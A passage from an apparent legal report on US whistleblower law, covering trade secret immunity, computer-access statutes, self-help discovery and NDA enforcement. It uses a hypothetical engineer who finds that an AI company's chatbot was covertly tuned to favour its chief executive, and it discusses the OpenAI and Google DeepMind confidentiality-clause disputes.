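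Christian won partly because she took her employer's documents before Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The drug company Lannett dismissed her in January 2015, and she kept a large quantity of company documents. She sued for discrimination, and during discovery she produced more than 22,000 pages that she had already given to her lawyers. Lannett then brought trade secret claims against her. The Act did not apply to her original taking of the documents, so the judge considered only her disclosure to her own lawyers under a discovery order and held that the immunity covered it. Lannett had offered no facts suggesting that she or her lawyers meant to show the secrets to anyone except Lannett.

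The judge in *Christian* did not have to decide whether a whistleblower could copy 22,000 pages after May 2016, so the ruling does not establish permission to take that many. The case does show the advantage of suing first, because the employee's discrimination claim gave the judge an obvious explanation for why her lawyers had the documents.

In *Sorensen*, the judge accepted that the immunity protected disclosures to a lawyer and to the Justice Department about possible health care fraud. But the plaintiffs also alleged that the defendant had used their secrets to solicit patients and encourage malpractice suits, and the judge refused to extend the immunity to those uses. Similarly, if an engineer gave training records to a lawyer and later used them to build a product at a rival company, the immunity would protect the disclosure but not the later use.

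A trade secret claim can also fail early because the company has not explained what its secrets are. DLA Piper's *Federal courts split on trade secret identification requirements under the DTSA* (2026) reports that federal appeals courts split in 2025 over when a company must do this. Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026) describes the Fourth Circuit's standard as exacting even at the pleading stage. A month later, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, was more lenient. It reversed a trial judge who had struck out nine of a company's eleven claims for not identifying the secrets precisely enough when discovery began. An engineer in San Francisco is therefore less likely to end a federal case early by arguing that the company described what was secret about a system prompt too vaguely.

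### The FirstEnergy files

The pleadings in Michael Pircio's case, unlike those of most of the other employees, supported immunity. In March 2020 he joined Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate accounting and internal controls. That summer the Speaker of the Ohio House, Larry Householder, was indicted in a scandal that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files from a password-protected workspace and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The SEC apparently opened an investigation.

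FirstEnergy and Clearsulting alleged that Pircio downloaded 57 files after Clearsulting dismissed him on 30 July. They also alleged that some of the files had nothing to do with his assignments and some were older than his employment. On 20 August Clearsulting demanded that he delete whatever he had taken. His lawyer replied the next day that Pircio had shared the documents only with his lawyer and, through his lawyer, with government officials.

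The companies attached this letter to their complaint. It contained answers to the questions that had defeated Loftus, and its wording closely followed section 1833(b). Calabrese concluded that the companies' own pleadings established the immunity, and dismissed the trade secret claims under both federal and Ohio law.

The companies argued that discovery might show that Pircio had not acted "solely" to report a violation. Calabrese called this speculation, since the companies had alleged no other purpose and no other recipient. He added that mixed motives would not matter as long as Pircio had disclosed the files only to people the statute allows. Hillman had held similar uncertainty against the employee. The difference between the two approaches could decide the case of an engineer who strongly dislikes the chief executive.

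The weak point in this part of the ruling is its heavy reliance on the letter. A company can attach a letter to show that it received one, without accepting that everything in it is true. Another judge might have wanted sworn evidence from Pircio before treating the lawyer's account as established. Companies can also leave such letters out of their complaints, although judges may still consider a document that the defendant supplies if the complaint refers to it and it is central to the claims.

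### Whether the immunity reaches the copying

The companies' more difficult argument was that section 1833(b) mentions only disclosure, but they were also suing over acquisition. They argued that even if Pircio was free to give the files to a lawyer, he could still be liable for obtaining them. Taylor and Stein had taken the same view in 2019, before any court had ruled on it.

Calabrese rejected the argument. Acquiring a secret is misappropriation only if someone used "improper means". The Act's definition of that phrase lists wrongs such as theft and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. It does not mention exceeding the access an employer has allowed, which is what the companies accused Pircio of doing.

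Calabrese then considered whether the employee's conduct fit any of the improper means listed in the definition. The companies had not alleged theft in their complaint or argued it in their briefs, and in Calabrese's view theft does not cover misusing access a person already has. The other possibility was a breach of secrecy, but the only disclosure in the pleadings was to the lawyer and the SEC, and the immunity covered that. The acquisition theory therefore failed because the companies had not shown any improper means.

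The companies also relied on section 1833(b)(5), under which the immunity does not excuse acts that other law prohibits, such as "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Taylor and Stein had cited the same words as proof that Congress distinguished between disclosing a secret and acquiring it. Calabrese noted that Congress wrote "unauthorized means" here, not "improper means", and inferred that the phrases differ in meaning. On this reading, subsection (b)(5) preserves claims under other statutes, such as the federal law against computer hacking, but does not revive a trade secret claim that the immunity has defeated.

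The judge also reasoned that it would be nearly nonsensical to protect a whistleblower who gives a document to a lawyer but punish the same person for having obtained it.

This reasoning helps employees a great deal, but some of it is open to attack. The definition of improper means begins with "includes", which lawyers usually read as introducing examples, not a complete list. On that reading, a judge could decide that taking files outside one's permissions is close enough to theft or espionage to count. Calabrese treated the absence of such conduct from the list as nearly decisive and did not discuss this possibility.

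Calabrese's treatment of secrecy is also debatable, because he looked only at who eventually received the files. Pircio's contract forbade him to "appropriate" confidential information as well as to disclose it, and FirstEnergy had prohibited Clearsulting's staff from copying its information without approval. A company could argue that an employee breaches a duty of secrecy by moving a file to an insecure place, even before anyone else sees it. That argument would be stronger for a model checkpoint on an unencrypted drive in the employee's flat than for a printed page in a lawyer's safe.

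The companies' allegations were worse for Pircio than the ruling suggests. They claimed that he downloaded the files without authorisation after his dismissal. A former employee arguably has no permission left to exceed. But the companies had mostly presented the case as one of exceeded authority, and Clearsulting conceded at the hearing that Pircio was not a hacker. A better-drafted complaint might have produced a different outcome.

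The result that Calabrese wanted to avoid is also not quite as strange as it first appears. Congress could sensibly have decided to protect people who report what they already know, or what they come across in their job, without protecting someone who breaks into a records room. The Senate committee's statement that it was immunising "the act of disclosure" fits that view. But an immunity for giving documents to a lawyer would achieve very little if the company could always sue the employee for copying them.

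A middle position would protect employees who copy files they could already open, but leave people liable if they steal a password or trick a colleague. Misrepresentation is expressly an improper means, so lying to get access would remain risky even under Calabrese's reading. This position would explain the result in *Pircio* better than the timing of the downloads does. It would also favour the engineer, who still works for the company and can open all four items with an ordinary login.

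Even so, the engineer could not rely on *Pircio* with much confidence. One federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so a California court could disagree with the Ohio one. Any company that has read the opinion will allege theft, particularly if the missing file is a checkpoint worth tens of millions of dollars. The judge would then have to decide whether the immunity covers stealing a file and giving it only to a lawyer. Calabrese wrote that section 1833(b) contains no exception for improper acquisition, which would help the engineer, but the case did not depend on that question because nobody had alleged theft.

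No federal appeals court appears to have settled the issue. Calabrese cites a Tenth Circuit decision as the appeal in *Sorensen*, but it dates from 2019, so it cannot have reviewed the 2020 immunity ruling. Appeals courts have decided other questions under the Act. In October 2026, for example, the Tenth Circuit ruled on when a court has power over defendants from another state, according to IP Update's *Defend Trade Secrets Act/DTSA*. Until an appeals court rules on the acquisition question, an employee's protection will depend partly on which judge hears the case.

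### Contract and computer claims

Pircio's contract prohibited disclosure of confidential information, and Clearsulting sued for breach. Section 1833(b) refers only to trade secret law, but Clearsulting had written the immunity into its employment agreement. Judge Calabrese held that the company therefore could not use the contract to punish activity the immunity protects. It could still pursue any breach that fell outside the immunity, but the judge did not decide whether there was one. An engineer may benefit from checking whether their NDA contains similar wording, since many employers include it to satisfy the Act's notice requirement.

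The companies also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Pircio did not argue that the immunity covered this claim. He won on it because the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, reads the Act as aimed at hackers, not at employees who misuse information they can access. The claim against Bodor under the Act survived, partly because, as Taylor and Stein report, she had not shown that the Act was a "trade secret law" to which the immunity could apply.

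Calabrese's order left both sides free to continue the dispute in an Ohio court. The federal court's jurisdiction had rested on the federal claims, so once those were gone, the judge dismissed the remaining claims without prejudice. The companies could still bring what remained of the contract claim and a claim based on an Ohio computer crime statute, and Pircio could still sue Clearsulting for retaliation and wrongful dismissal.

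### What a lawsuit costs the employee

The opinions do not record what the employees paid their lawyers, but other burdens are easier to see. Loftus had to surrender his documents and swear an affidavit, and Hillman denied his request for costs and fees. Menell thought Unum should have paid Loftus's fees for bringing the trade secret claim in bad faith, a remedy the Act allows. Young's new employer also became a defendant, which could make other companies nervous about hiring a known whistleblower.

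Pircio won, but he had also agreed to an injunction earlier in the case, and the dismissal came more than six months after his lawyer's letter. An AI company could afford to litigate for much longer, and an engineer might reasonably return the evidence just to end the lawsuit.

By then, however, the SEC had Pircio's files, because his lawyer had passed them on before Clearsulting demanded their deletion. Loftus's lawyer, by contrast, was still holding papers when Hillman ordered that no third party receive them without permission. A lawyer for the engineer would have a strong reason to send the system prompt and the internal messages to a regulator before the company could get a similar order.

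## Other US liability for copying files, and the tests for how much was taken

An employee who defeats a trade secret claim may still have broken another law in obtaining the files, and the company may still fire the employee for copying them. Section 1833(b)(5) of the U.S. Code preserves liability under other laws but does not create an offence, so a company that invokes it has to name another law that made the access unlawful. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the most threatening of these laws because violating it can be a crime as well as grounds for a civil suit.

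### Open and closed folders

The Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and obtains information as a result. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. Appeals courts had long disagreed about whether the Act covers people who may open a file but do so for a forbidden reason. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Nathan Van Buren v. United States* (2021), three months after the ruling in Pircio's case.

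Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence plate database after an acquaintance offered him about $5,000 to do so as part of an FBI sting. His department had trained him not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the Act, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the decision upholding his conviction, because he was entitled to retrieve licence plate records, whatever his reason.

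Much of the argument concerned the word "so" in the Act's definition of exceeding authorised access, which is using permitted access to obtain information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to cover any limit the employer had clearly stated, including limits on purpose. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, thought it referred only to the method already described, using a computer the person may access. In her example, an employee who may open Folder Y does not violate the Act by taking files from it for a prohibited purpose, but an employee with no access to Folder X does violate it by getting in. The government's reading would make it a crime to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

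The engineer in the invented case can open all four items with an ordinary login, so all four are in Folder Y. It makes no difference under the Act whether the engineer opens the preference examples to fix a fault or to collect evidence for a regulator. If only a small team could open the checkpoints, and the engineer got in through a flaw in the storage system's permissions, the checkpoints would be in Folder X and a good motive would not be a defence. An engineer with broad permissions can gather evidence with little risk under this Act, while a colleague with narrow permissions could commit a crime by obtaining the same files. This is unfortunate, because a company that takes care to hide a manipulation will probably also restrict who can open the records of it.

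The Supreme Court noted that a right to see information in some other form, such as a paper file from human resources, does not excuse hacking into the electronic version. If a manager had shown the engineer printouts of the internal messages, the engineer still could not break into the manager's mailbox for the originals.

### When only a policy bars the way

A harder case is a folder that the engineer can open, although company policy bars staff on other projects from doing so. The Supreme Court left open whether such a policy can make the folder legally off limits or whether only technical barriers count.

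The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for employees on this point in October 2025, in *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau; Jamie Badaczewski* (FindLaw). Durenleau was at home with COVID and needed a password for an urgent task, so she gave her login to a colleague, Badaczewski, who opened a spreadsheet of passwords on Durenleau's work computer and emailed it to her. This broke several company policies. The court held that, without evidence of "code-based hacking", current employees do not violate the Act by breaking workplace rules on computer use. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 30 March 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026), so the ruling stands but does not bind other circuits.

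An engineer in San Francisco would be subject to Ninth Circuit law. In 2012, that court's judges expressed a similar worry about making criminal liability depend on private policies that few people read. But the court later upheld the convictions of former employees who had used a colleague's login after their company revoked their own access. Borrowing a password to reach the checkpoints would be a serious mistake, even though Badaczewski escaped liability for using one at its owner's request.

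The timing of access also matters. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Frances Eddings* (2025), Jude Denis had stopped working for a cancer charity but could still open a board member's email account. She downloaded internal documents, and her friend Eddings threatened to release them unless the charity paid. The court vacated Eddings's conviction under the Act because Denis's resignation did not by itself end her permission to use the account, and the charity had done nothing to withdraw that permission before she read the emails.

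The ruling protects departing employees less than it might seem to. The Third Circuit said an email withdrawing permission might be enough to end it, even if the login still works, and that a contract might end permission automatically on resignation. The court did not decide whether dismissal ends permission, though the Sixth Circuit has treated it as doing so. An engineer who learns they have been dismissed but whose account still works should not use it. *Purloined Letters*, a paper for employers by Ellis, Jones and colleagues at the law firm Littler Mendelson, describes how a man named Ashman used his old login after losing his job to collect evidence for a discrimination complaint. Police arrested him, and a court ordered him to return the documents he had improperly obtained. He later got many of the same documents through ordinary discovery.

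A company suing under the Act must also show "damage" or "loss". The Supreme Court observed that the Act defines both in terms of technological harm, such as corrupted files, and that these definitions are a poor fit for cases where an employee misuses information they are allowed to see. Copying four megabytes of preference examples leaves the originals intact, but deleting the originals, or wiping a work laptop to hide the copying, could cause the kind of damage the Act covers.

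State computer laws may be broader. The Ohio statute that the companies invoked against Pircio makes it a crime to access a network beyond one's authority. Section 502 of California's Penal Code covers people who knowingly access a computer system and copy data from it without permission, so an engineer with a valid login could still face a dispute over permission to copy it.

### Conversion and the duty of loyalty

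Conversion, the property claim through which Loftus lost his papers, fits boxes of original documents better than digital copies, because a company still has its files after someone copies them. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm that advises employers, lists conversion among the claims a company could bring against a whistleblower, but warns that the company generally has to prove harm and damages.

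Employees also owe their employer a duty of loyalty. In *NRA Group*, the Third Circuit said that under Pennsylvania law this duty includes not competing with the employer and not using its confidential information for their own or anyone else's purposes. The debt collection firm argued that its employees were disloyal when they broke its security policies. The court disagreed because the employees had been trying to solve a work problem and every case the firm cited involved some form of competition.

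A whistleblower is less obviously acting for the employer's benefit than somebody renewing a licence. The engineer could argue that the company is the victim, because its chief executive is using its main product for private ends. That argument would be stronger if the board didn't know about the manipulation, and would mostly fail if the board had approved it.

A company may have difficulty proving damages under either theory. It cannot make a whistleblower who sues under the False Claims Act reimburse what it has to pay the government. Ellis and colleagues report that companies have had modest success with claims for other harm, especially when the employee took documents unrelated to the fraud. A company that lost customers because the public learned about a concealed instruction would have trouble showing that the copying caused the loss, rather than the instruction.

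### Dismissal for copying

The immunity covers only legal liability, so it does not stop a company from dismissing an engineer for copying files, even if the engineer gives them only to a lawyer. Any protection has to come from a law against retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the False Claims Act and the discrimination statutes all prohibit retaliation, but each protects only certain kinds of complaint, so an engineer who reports a biased chatbot would first have to find one that covers that report.

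The company will then say that it objected to the copying, not to the report. Clearsulting said this about Pircio, although it alleged in its own complaint that he downloaded the files after it dismissed him.

Copying files secretly can also make retaliation harder to prove. Ellis and colleagues describe an in-house lawyer, "John Doe", who secretly copied documents he believed showed fraud against the government. His retaliation claim failed partly because nobody at the company knew about the copying until after he had left, so it could not have been the reason he lost his job. Congress has since widened the False Claims Act's protection, but an employee still has to connect the dismissal to something the employer knew about. An engineer who hides the copying to keep the evidence safe may also need to report the problem openly to be able to prove retaliation later.

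### What courts weigh

Lawyers call an employee's copying of evidence without a court order or the employer's consent "self-help discovery". Judges have neither approved it in general nor ruled it out, and an influential test comes from the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008). Kathy Niswander, a claims adjuster, had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she had none about pay, so she sent confidential files on customers' insurance claims, which she thought would help her remember incidents of retaliation. The company dismissed her for breaching its privacy policy, and the court ruled in its favour after considering:

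- how she had obtained the documents
- who received them
- what they contained, including how relevant they were and how much the company needed to keep them confidential
- why she handed them over, and whether it was in response to a discovery request
- how far the company's privacy policy extended
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaching the policy

Niswander obtained the files innocently and gave them only to her lawyers. She lost mainly because the files had little to do with her claim and she could have recorded her memories without sending anyone's insurance file.

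Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive in New Jersey, did better with far more documents. She believed that her employer, Curtiss-Wright, had promoted a less qualified man over her because of her sex, and she copied about 1,800 pages for her lawyers. She later gave them the man's performance appraisal, which they used to question a witness. The company dismissed her. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court reinstated a jury verdict for Quinlan on narrow grounds. It held that the company could lawfully have dismissed her for taking the appraisal, but not for her lawyers' use of it in the case.

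The New Jersey test is similar to Niswander's, with two refinements. An employee who comes across a document during ordinary work is in a better position than one who searches for it, which favours an engineer who found the concealed line while tracing a fault. The court also asks why the employee copied the document instead of describing it to a lawyer, who could then request it. An employee has a better reason to copy a system prompt that someone can delete in seconds than a personnel file that the company will probably keep for years.

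These tests decide employment claims and may not protect anyone from prosecution. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), Saavedra, an employee of a New Jersey school board, was suing it for discrimination when its lawyers learned that she had several hundred of its documents, allegedly including confidential student records. A grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. She relied on *Quinlan*, but, as Ellis and colleagues recount, the state's supreme court refused to recognise a right to commit what would otherwise be a crime to pursue a discrimination case. The ruling allowed the prosecution to continue without deciding whether she was guilty.

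Ellis and colleagues say prosecutions are rare. They warn employers that a company that asks for one loses control over the case, and that investigators may become more interested in what the documents reveal than in the theft. A company that reported the theft of a manipulated system prompt would have to show the prompt to a prosecutor.

### Targeted and wholesale copying

How much an employee copied and how closely the files relate to the suspected wrongdoing often matter most. These also affect several of the other factors. Someone who takes only relevant files exposes fewer real secrets and can more easily explain their purpose.

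*Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011) is the standard warning against copying too much. Mary Cafasso copied almost 11 gigabytes of data from her employer, General Dynamics, before bringing a False Claims Act suit. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her suit and a judgment against her for breaching her confidentiality agreement. The court accepted that public policy might sometimes excuse a whistleblower from such an agreement, but not for what it called a "vast and indiscriminate appropriation" of the company's files. It said anyone seeking an exception would have to show why removing the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue the claim.

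Two former sales representatives of the medical device company Masimo met that sort of standard a year later. They copied files from their hard drives as they left, in breach of their agreements. The judge held that this was not wrongful because they were trying to expose fraud against the government and had taken only documents relevant to it.

*Erhart v. BofI* is harder to classify. Erhart, an internal auditor at a federally chartered bank, took a large volume of material, including audit reports, correspondence from regulators, and customers' Social Security numbers. He sent files to personal email accounts and put some on his mother's computer. A federal judge in California still ruled in 2017 that he could argue public policy protected him from the bank's claims. According to Ellis and colleagues, the judge considered, for each instance, what Erhart took, whether he took it selectively,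 and what reason he gave.

Ellis and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), in which a Virginia judge applying California law wrote that whistleblowers may not "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of proprietary documents just because they might be useful. The judge ordered the employee to return the documents and wait for discovery.

The two rulings are more compatible than they look. The Virginia judge acknowledged that the threat of destroyed evidence could justify extraordinary measures, but the employee had not claimed there was such a threat. Erhart gave a reason for each kind of document. He was also defending himself against the bank's claims, while the employee in *Jennings* was trying to keep the papers. The number of pages probably matters less than whether the employee can explain why they needed them, though someone who has copied everything will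 rarely be able to explain each part.

When a whistleblower has taken too many files, courts have sometimes separated the relevant ones from the rest. In *Shmushkovich v. Home Bound Healthcare* (2015), two whistleblowers made encrypted copies of the work files their employer had asked them to return, and one gave his copy to his lawyer, who kept it in a sealed envelope. The judge let them keep whatever was reasonably related to their fraud claims and ordered them to destroy the rest. They had to list what they had taken so that the company could dispute its relevance. In a 2014 case, a judge made a whistleblower return and delete all the company's data but had an independent expert preserve it for later use. Neither outcome was disastrous for the whistleblowers, but both cases were brought under the False Claims Act, where Ellis and colleagues find judges more sympathetic than in personal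 employment disputes. The engineer would have a better chance of similar treatment if a federal agency had bought the chatbot.

### The 2,000 examples and the whole data store

Suppose the 2,000 preference examples are in a data store with ten million others that the company uses in post-training. At two kilobytes per example, the whole store is 20 gigabytes, nearly twice what Cafasso took. It would fit on a memory stick, and copying all of it might take less effort than picking out the 2,000.

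| Question | The 2,000 examples | The whole data store |
|---|---|---|
| How did the engineer get them? | Found them during ordinary work | Made a bulk copy that no task required |
| How relevant are they? | Every example favours the chief executive | About one example in 5,000 does |
| How strong is the company's interest in secrecy? | Fairly weak, since they reveal little about its general methods | Very strong, since a rival could train on them |
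| Was there a less intrusive way? | Describing them to a lawyer, at the risk that someone deletes them | Copying only the 2,000 |

Both tests depend partly on who receives the files. Most judges who apply them would probably accept giving the 2,000 examples to a lawyer. Posting the examples online would weaken the whistleblower's defense, even if they had carefully limited what they took.

The engineer has one good argument for taking somewhat more. The company could say that the 2,000 examples are cherry-picked, and that the store also contains thousands that favour other executives or criticise this one. A random sample of 2,000 other examples would help to answer that objection and would add only four megabytes. The engineer could explain why the sample was necessary, as *Cafasso* requires, but would struggle to justify copying the millions of other examples.

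The explanation will be more convincing if the engineer writes it at the time of the copying. It could be a short note for the lawyer, listing each file, how the engineer came across it, what it appears to prove, and why they feared the company would delete it. If the engineer had to copy in a hurry and took too much, the lawyer could seal the excess unread and offer to let a court decide what to do with it.

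## Nondisclosure agreements and the limits on enforcing them

An employee who copies only the relevant files and gives them only to a lawyer may still have breached a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). The engineer in the hypothetical case signed one on joining the company, so the company could sue for breach of contract even if its trade secret claim failed. American law restricts such suits mainly where they would obstruct a report to the government, and it gives much less protection to someone who goes to a newspaper.

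### Why a contract claim can outlast a trade secret claim

To enforce an NDA, a company mainly has to show that the employee agreed to keep information confidential and then revealed it. The company does not have to prove that the information was a trade secret. NDAs commonly cover any non-public information a person learns at work, whether or not a competitor would want it.

If the engineer's lawyer persuaded a judge that the concealed line was not a trade secret, the trade secret claim would fail, but the contract claim would survive. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a report by four advocacy organisations, suggests that an AI company's safety processes might be trade secrets while their results, such as a finding of substantial risk, might not be. An NDA can cover both the processes and the results.

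The US immunity leaves the same gap, because it bars liability only under "trade secret law". It can arguably be read more broadly, since Congress told employers to describe the immunity in their confidentiality contracts, and it would be odd if those contracts could take it away. Menell also cited lawsuits over NDAs as one reason for creating the immunity. But Congress could easily have added "or contract" and did not. Pircio escaped the problem only because his employer had written the immunity into his agreement.

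A contract claim can also last longer. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers, explains that Illinois's trade secret statute leaves contract remedies in place, as does the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state statutes. In Illinois, a company has five years to sue over a trade secret but ten to sue on a written NDA. If it learned of a December 2026 disclosure the day it happened, its trade secret claim would expire in December 2031 and its contract claim in December 2036.

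The contract claim is weaker in other respects. Breaking an NDA is not in itself a crime, and courts normally award only the loss the company can prove, without the exemplary damages available for wilful misappropriation. If the engineer shows the concealed line to a regulator who keeps it confidential, the company may have no loss to prove. Publication is riskier, because a customer who read the line in a newspaper might cancel a $10 million contract, and the company would try to recover that sum from the engineer. The engineer could reply that the manipulation drove the customer away, but the customer would not have known about it without the disclosure.

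### When public policy overrides an NDA

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract because enforcing it would harm the public. Whistleblowers rely on this public policy defence when a company sues them over an NDA. The judge weighs the company's interest in confidentiality against the public's interest in the disclosure.

The defence can fail because the employee took too much, as Mary Cafasso did. It can also fail because of who received the documents. The clearest recent example is *UL LLC v. Callington*, an August 2025 ruling by Andrea Wood, a federal trial judge in Illinois. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes the ruling for employers.

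Joshua Callington carried out more than 120 audits of factories and other suppliers for UL, a company that checks its customers' supply chains for labour abuses. He signed two agreements not to disclose confidential information without written permission. In September 2023 he contacted a journalist at the *New York Times*, and that December he was a named source in an article about auditors' failure to detect migrant child labour. UL investigated and found that he had moved more than 76,000 documents into his own possession, including to a Dropbox account. He had given the newspaper an unknown number of them, then deleted the files from his laptop.

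UL dismissed Callington and sued him for misappropriation, breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and conversion. He asked the judge to strike the complaint under Oregon's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly end lawsuits aimed at suppressing speech on public matters. (SLAPP stands for strategic lawsuit against public participation.)

Wood agreed that the speaker had addressed a matter of public interest in a public forum, but held that this did not excuse him from his agreements. Whistleblower statutes protect disclosures to government authorities and in official proceedings. In Wood's view, they do not establish a public policy in favour of giving an employer's confidential information to the press.

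The volume of documents made Callington an unsympathetic defendant, but the reasoning that Arnold & Porter quote concerns who received them. An engineer who sent a newspaper one sentence from a system prompt could answer the charge of indiscriminate copying much better, but would still face Wood's objection. The newspaper is in a different position because it never signed the NDA.

There is a good case for distinguishing officials from the press, because officials can investigate without making the secret public. Legislators presumably chose the permitted recipients on purpose, and a judge who added the press would override that choice. But some wrongdoing has no obvious regulator. An employee who reports child labour can point to laws against it, but an engineer who finds a chatbot secretly promoting its maker's chief executive may not find an agency willing to act. Wood's rule leaves that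 engineer with the fewest options, even though publicity might be the only practical remedy.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it came on an early motion, before anyone had decided whether Callington owed UL money. An engineer in San Francisco could argue that California courts should take a wider view. The *Erhart* ruling offers some support for that argument, though the judge did not approve disclosure to the press in general.

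### Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Employees who report a possible securities violation to the SEC do not have to rely on a judge's view of public policy, because the agency's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding direct communication with its staff about the violation. The prohibition expressly includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" (quoted in Troutman Pepper's *SDNY Backs SEC Whistleblower Protections, Clarifying Their Scope*, 2021).

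Troutman Pepper discuss a case in which a sports memorabilia company made investors sign settlements that stopped them from approaching government agencies. The company also sued investors to discourage them from reporting, and publicised the lawsuits. In November 2021 Judge Victor Marrero, in New York, ruled that the company had violated Rule 21F-17. He rejected its arguments that the SEC had no power to make the rule, that the rule infringed free speech, and that it protected only employees. His rejection of the last argument could help a contractor or an investor who learns of a manipulated model.

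Arnold & Porter counted 34 SEC enforcement actions over restrictive agreements as of December 2025, fewer than three a year since the SEC's rule against impeding reports to the agency was adopted in 2011. The number understates the rule's effect, because a company can violate the rule through wording alone. Arnold & Porter note that the SEC has acted against public and private companies whose agreements failed to say that people could report to the agency, and they advise employers to add an explicit exception. An engineer whose NDA contains this exception probably has it because of earlier enforcement against other companies.

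The rule protects communication with SEC staff but does not mention copying files beforehand. The communication also has to concern a possible securities violation, which usually means that someone misled investors. A hidden loyalty might qualify if the company had told investors that its model was impartial, or if its chief executive was using the company's main product for private political ends without telling investors. Someone who merely thinks that the chatbot is biased would have a weaker case. The Justice Department and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission have comparable provisions in their whistleblower programmes, according to Arnold & Porter, but those do not create a general right to report anything to any agency.

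### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter that followed

Companies can make employees keep quiet without suing them. In 2024, people leaving OpenAI came under pressure to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. Unlike an NDA, which protects particular information, such an agreement can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Threatening to withhold vested equity is more effective than threatening to sue, because the company does not have to prove a breach or a loss. If the company withholds the equity, the employee has to sue and pay for the lawsuit.

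OpenAI removed the agreements. Wilson and colleagues credit a public letter by AI employees, while Sayidali and colleagues credit press coverage. Press coverage is the likelier explanation, because Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), published on the day of the letter, already described the exit agreements as a recent controversy.

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. Two had worked at Google DeepMind and the rest at OpenAI, and about half remained anonymous. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They said ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because many of the risks they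 feared were not illegal.

They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, which goes well beyond US law. Neither the US immunity nor the public policy defence in *Callington* would protect such a person. Even Wilson and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, would let whistleblowers give trade secrets to oversight bodies but keep public disclosure unlawful. A company could accept the letter's proposal by writing it into its NDAs, but it would then have to decide who judges whether the other processes have failed, since an employee and a manager will often disagree.

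In July 2024, OpenAI employees filed a complaint with the SEC under Rule 21F-17. Wilson and colleagues summarise three allegations about the company's agreements:

- they contained onerous non-disparagement clauses
- they made employees give up the financial awards that Congress offers to whistleblowers
- they required employees to get consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities

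If that account is right, the consent requirement was probably the most serious for anyone holding evidence, because asking the company before showing a file to an investigator gives it time to alter or delete the original. The complaint also relied on a federal criminal law against retaliating against people who give truthful information about federal offences. To connect AI safety with securities law, the employees argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that this theory would leave employees unprotected at a company that had made no such commitments. The case was still unresolved when they wrote in June 2025.

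Removing the non-disparagement terms did not end the uncertainty about confidential information. OpenAI stated that it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues question whether this is a promise not to punish people who make them, and note that the statement does not appear to cover disclosures to Congress. They also quote an anonymous AI employee who believed that using government channels would have breached their confidentiality agreements. That belief would often be wrong, at least for a confidential report of suspected lawbreaking, but an NDA can still deter someone who misunderstands it.

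### The request by Google DeepMind researchers

A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in autumn 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over Google's military AI work and criticised the company in a BBC interview. She said her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that she had decided to ignore it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) recounts that colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. By early November, employees were asking the company to remove the clauses.

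International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) attributes the details to a *Washington Post* report based on one employment contract and interviews with two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Nobody has disclosed how many people signed such terms, but dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about them, and some compared the restriction to George Orwell's *1984*.

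Google told employees that it does not enforce the restriction against people who have left, and it dropped the post-employment ban from contracts for new staff. It has not amended existing contracts. A spokesperson quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* said the company had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

The researchers have good reason to want more than an assurance, because a company can change its policy when its management changes, or make an exception for a particular critic. A former employee could cite the assurance in court, but a signed release would probably end the matter sooner. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes anonymous employees, one of whom thought that an unenforceable clause could only be there "to basically intimidate people".

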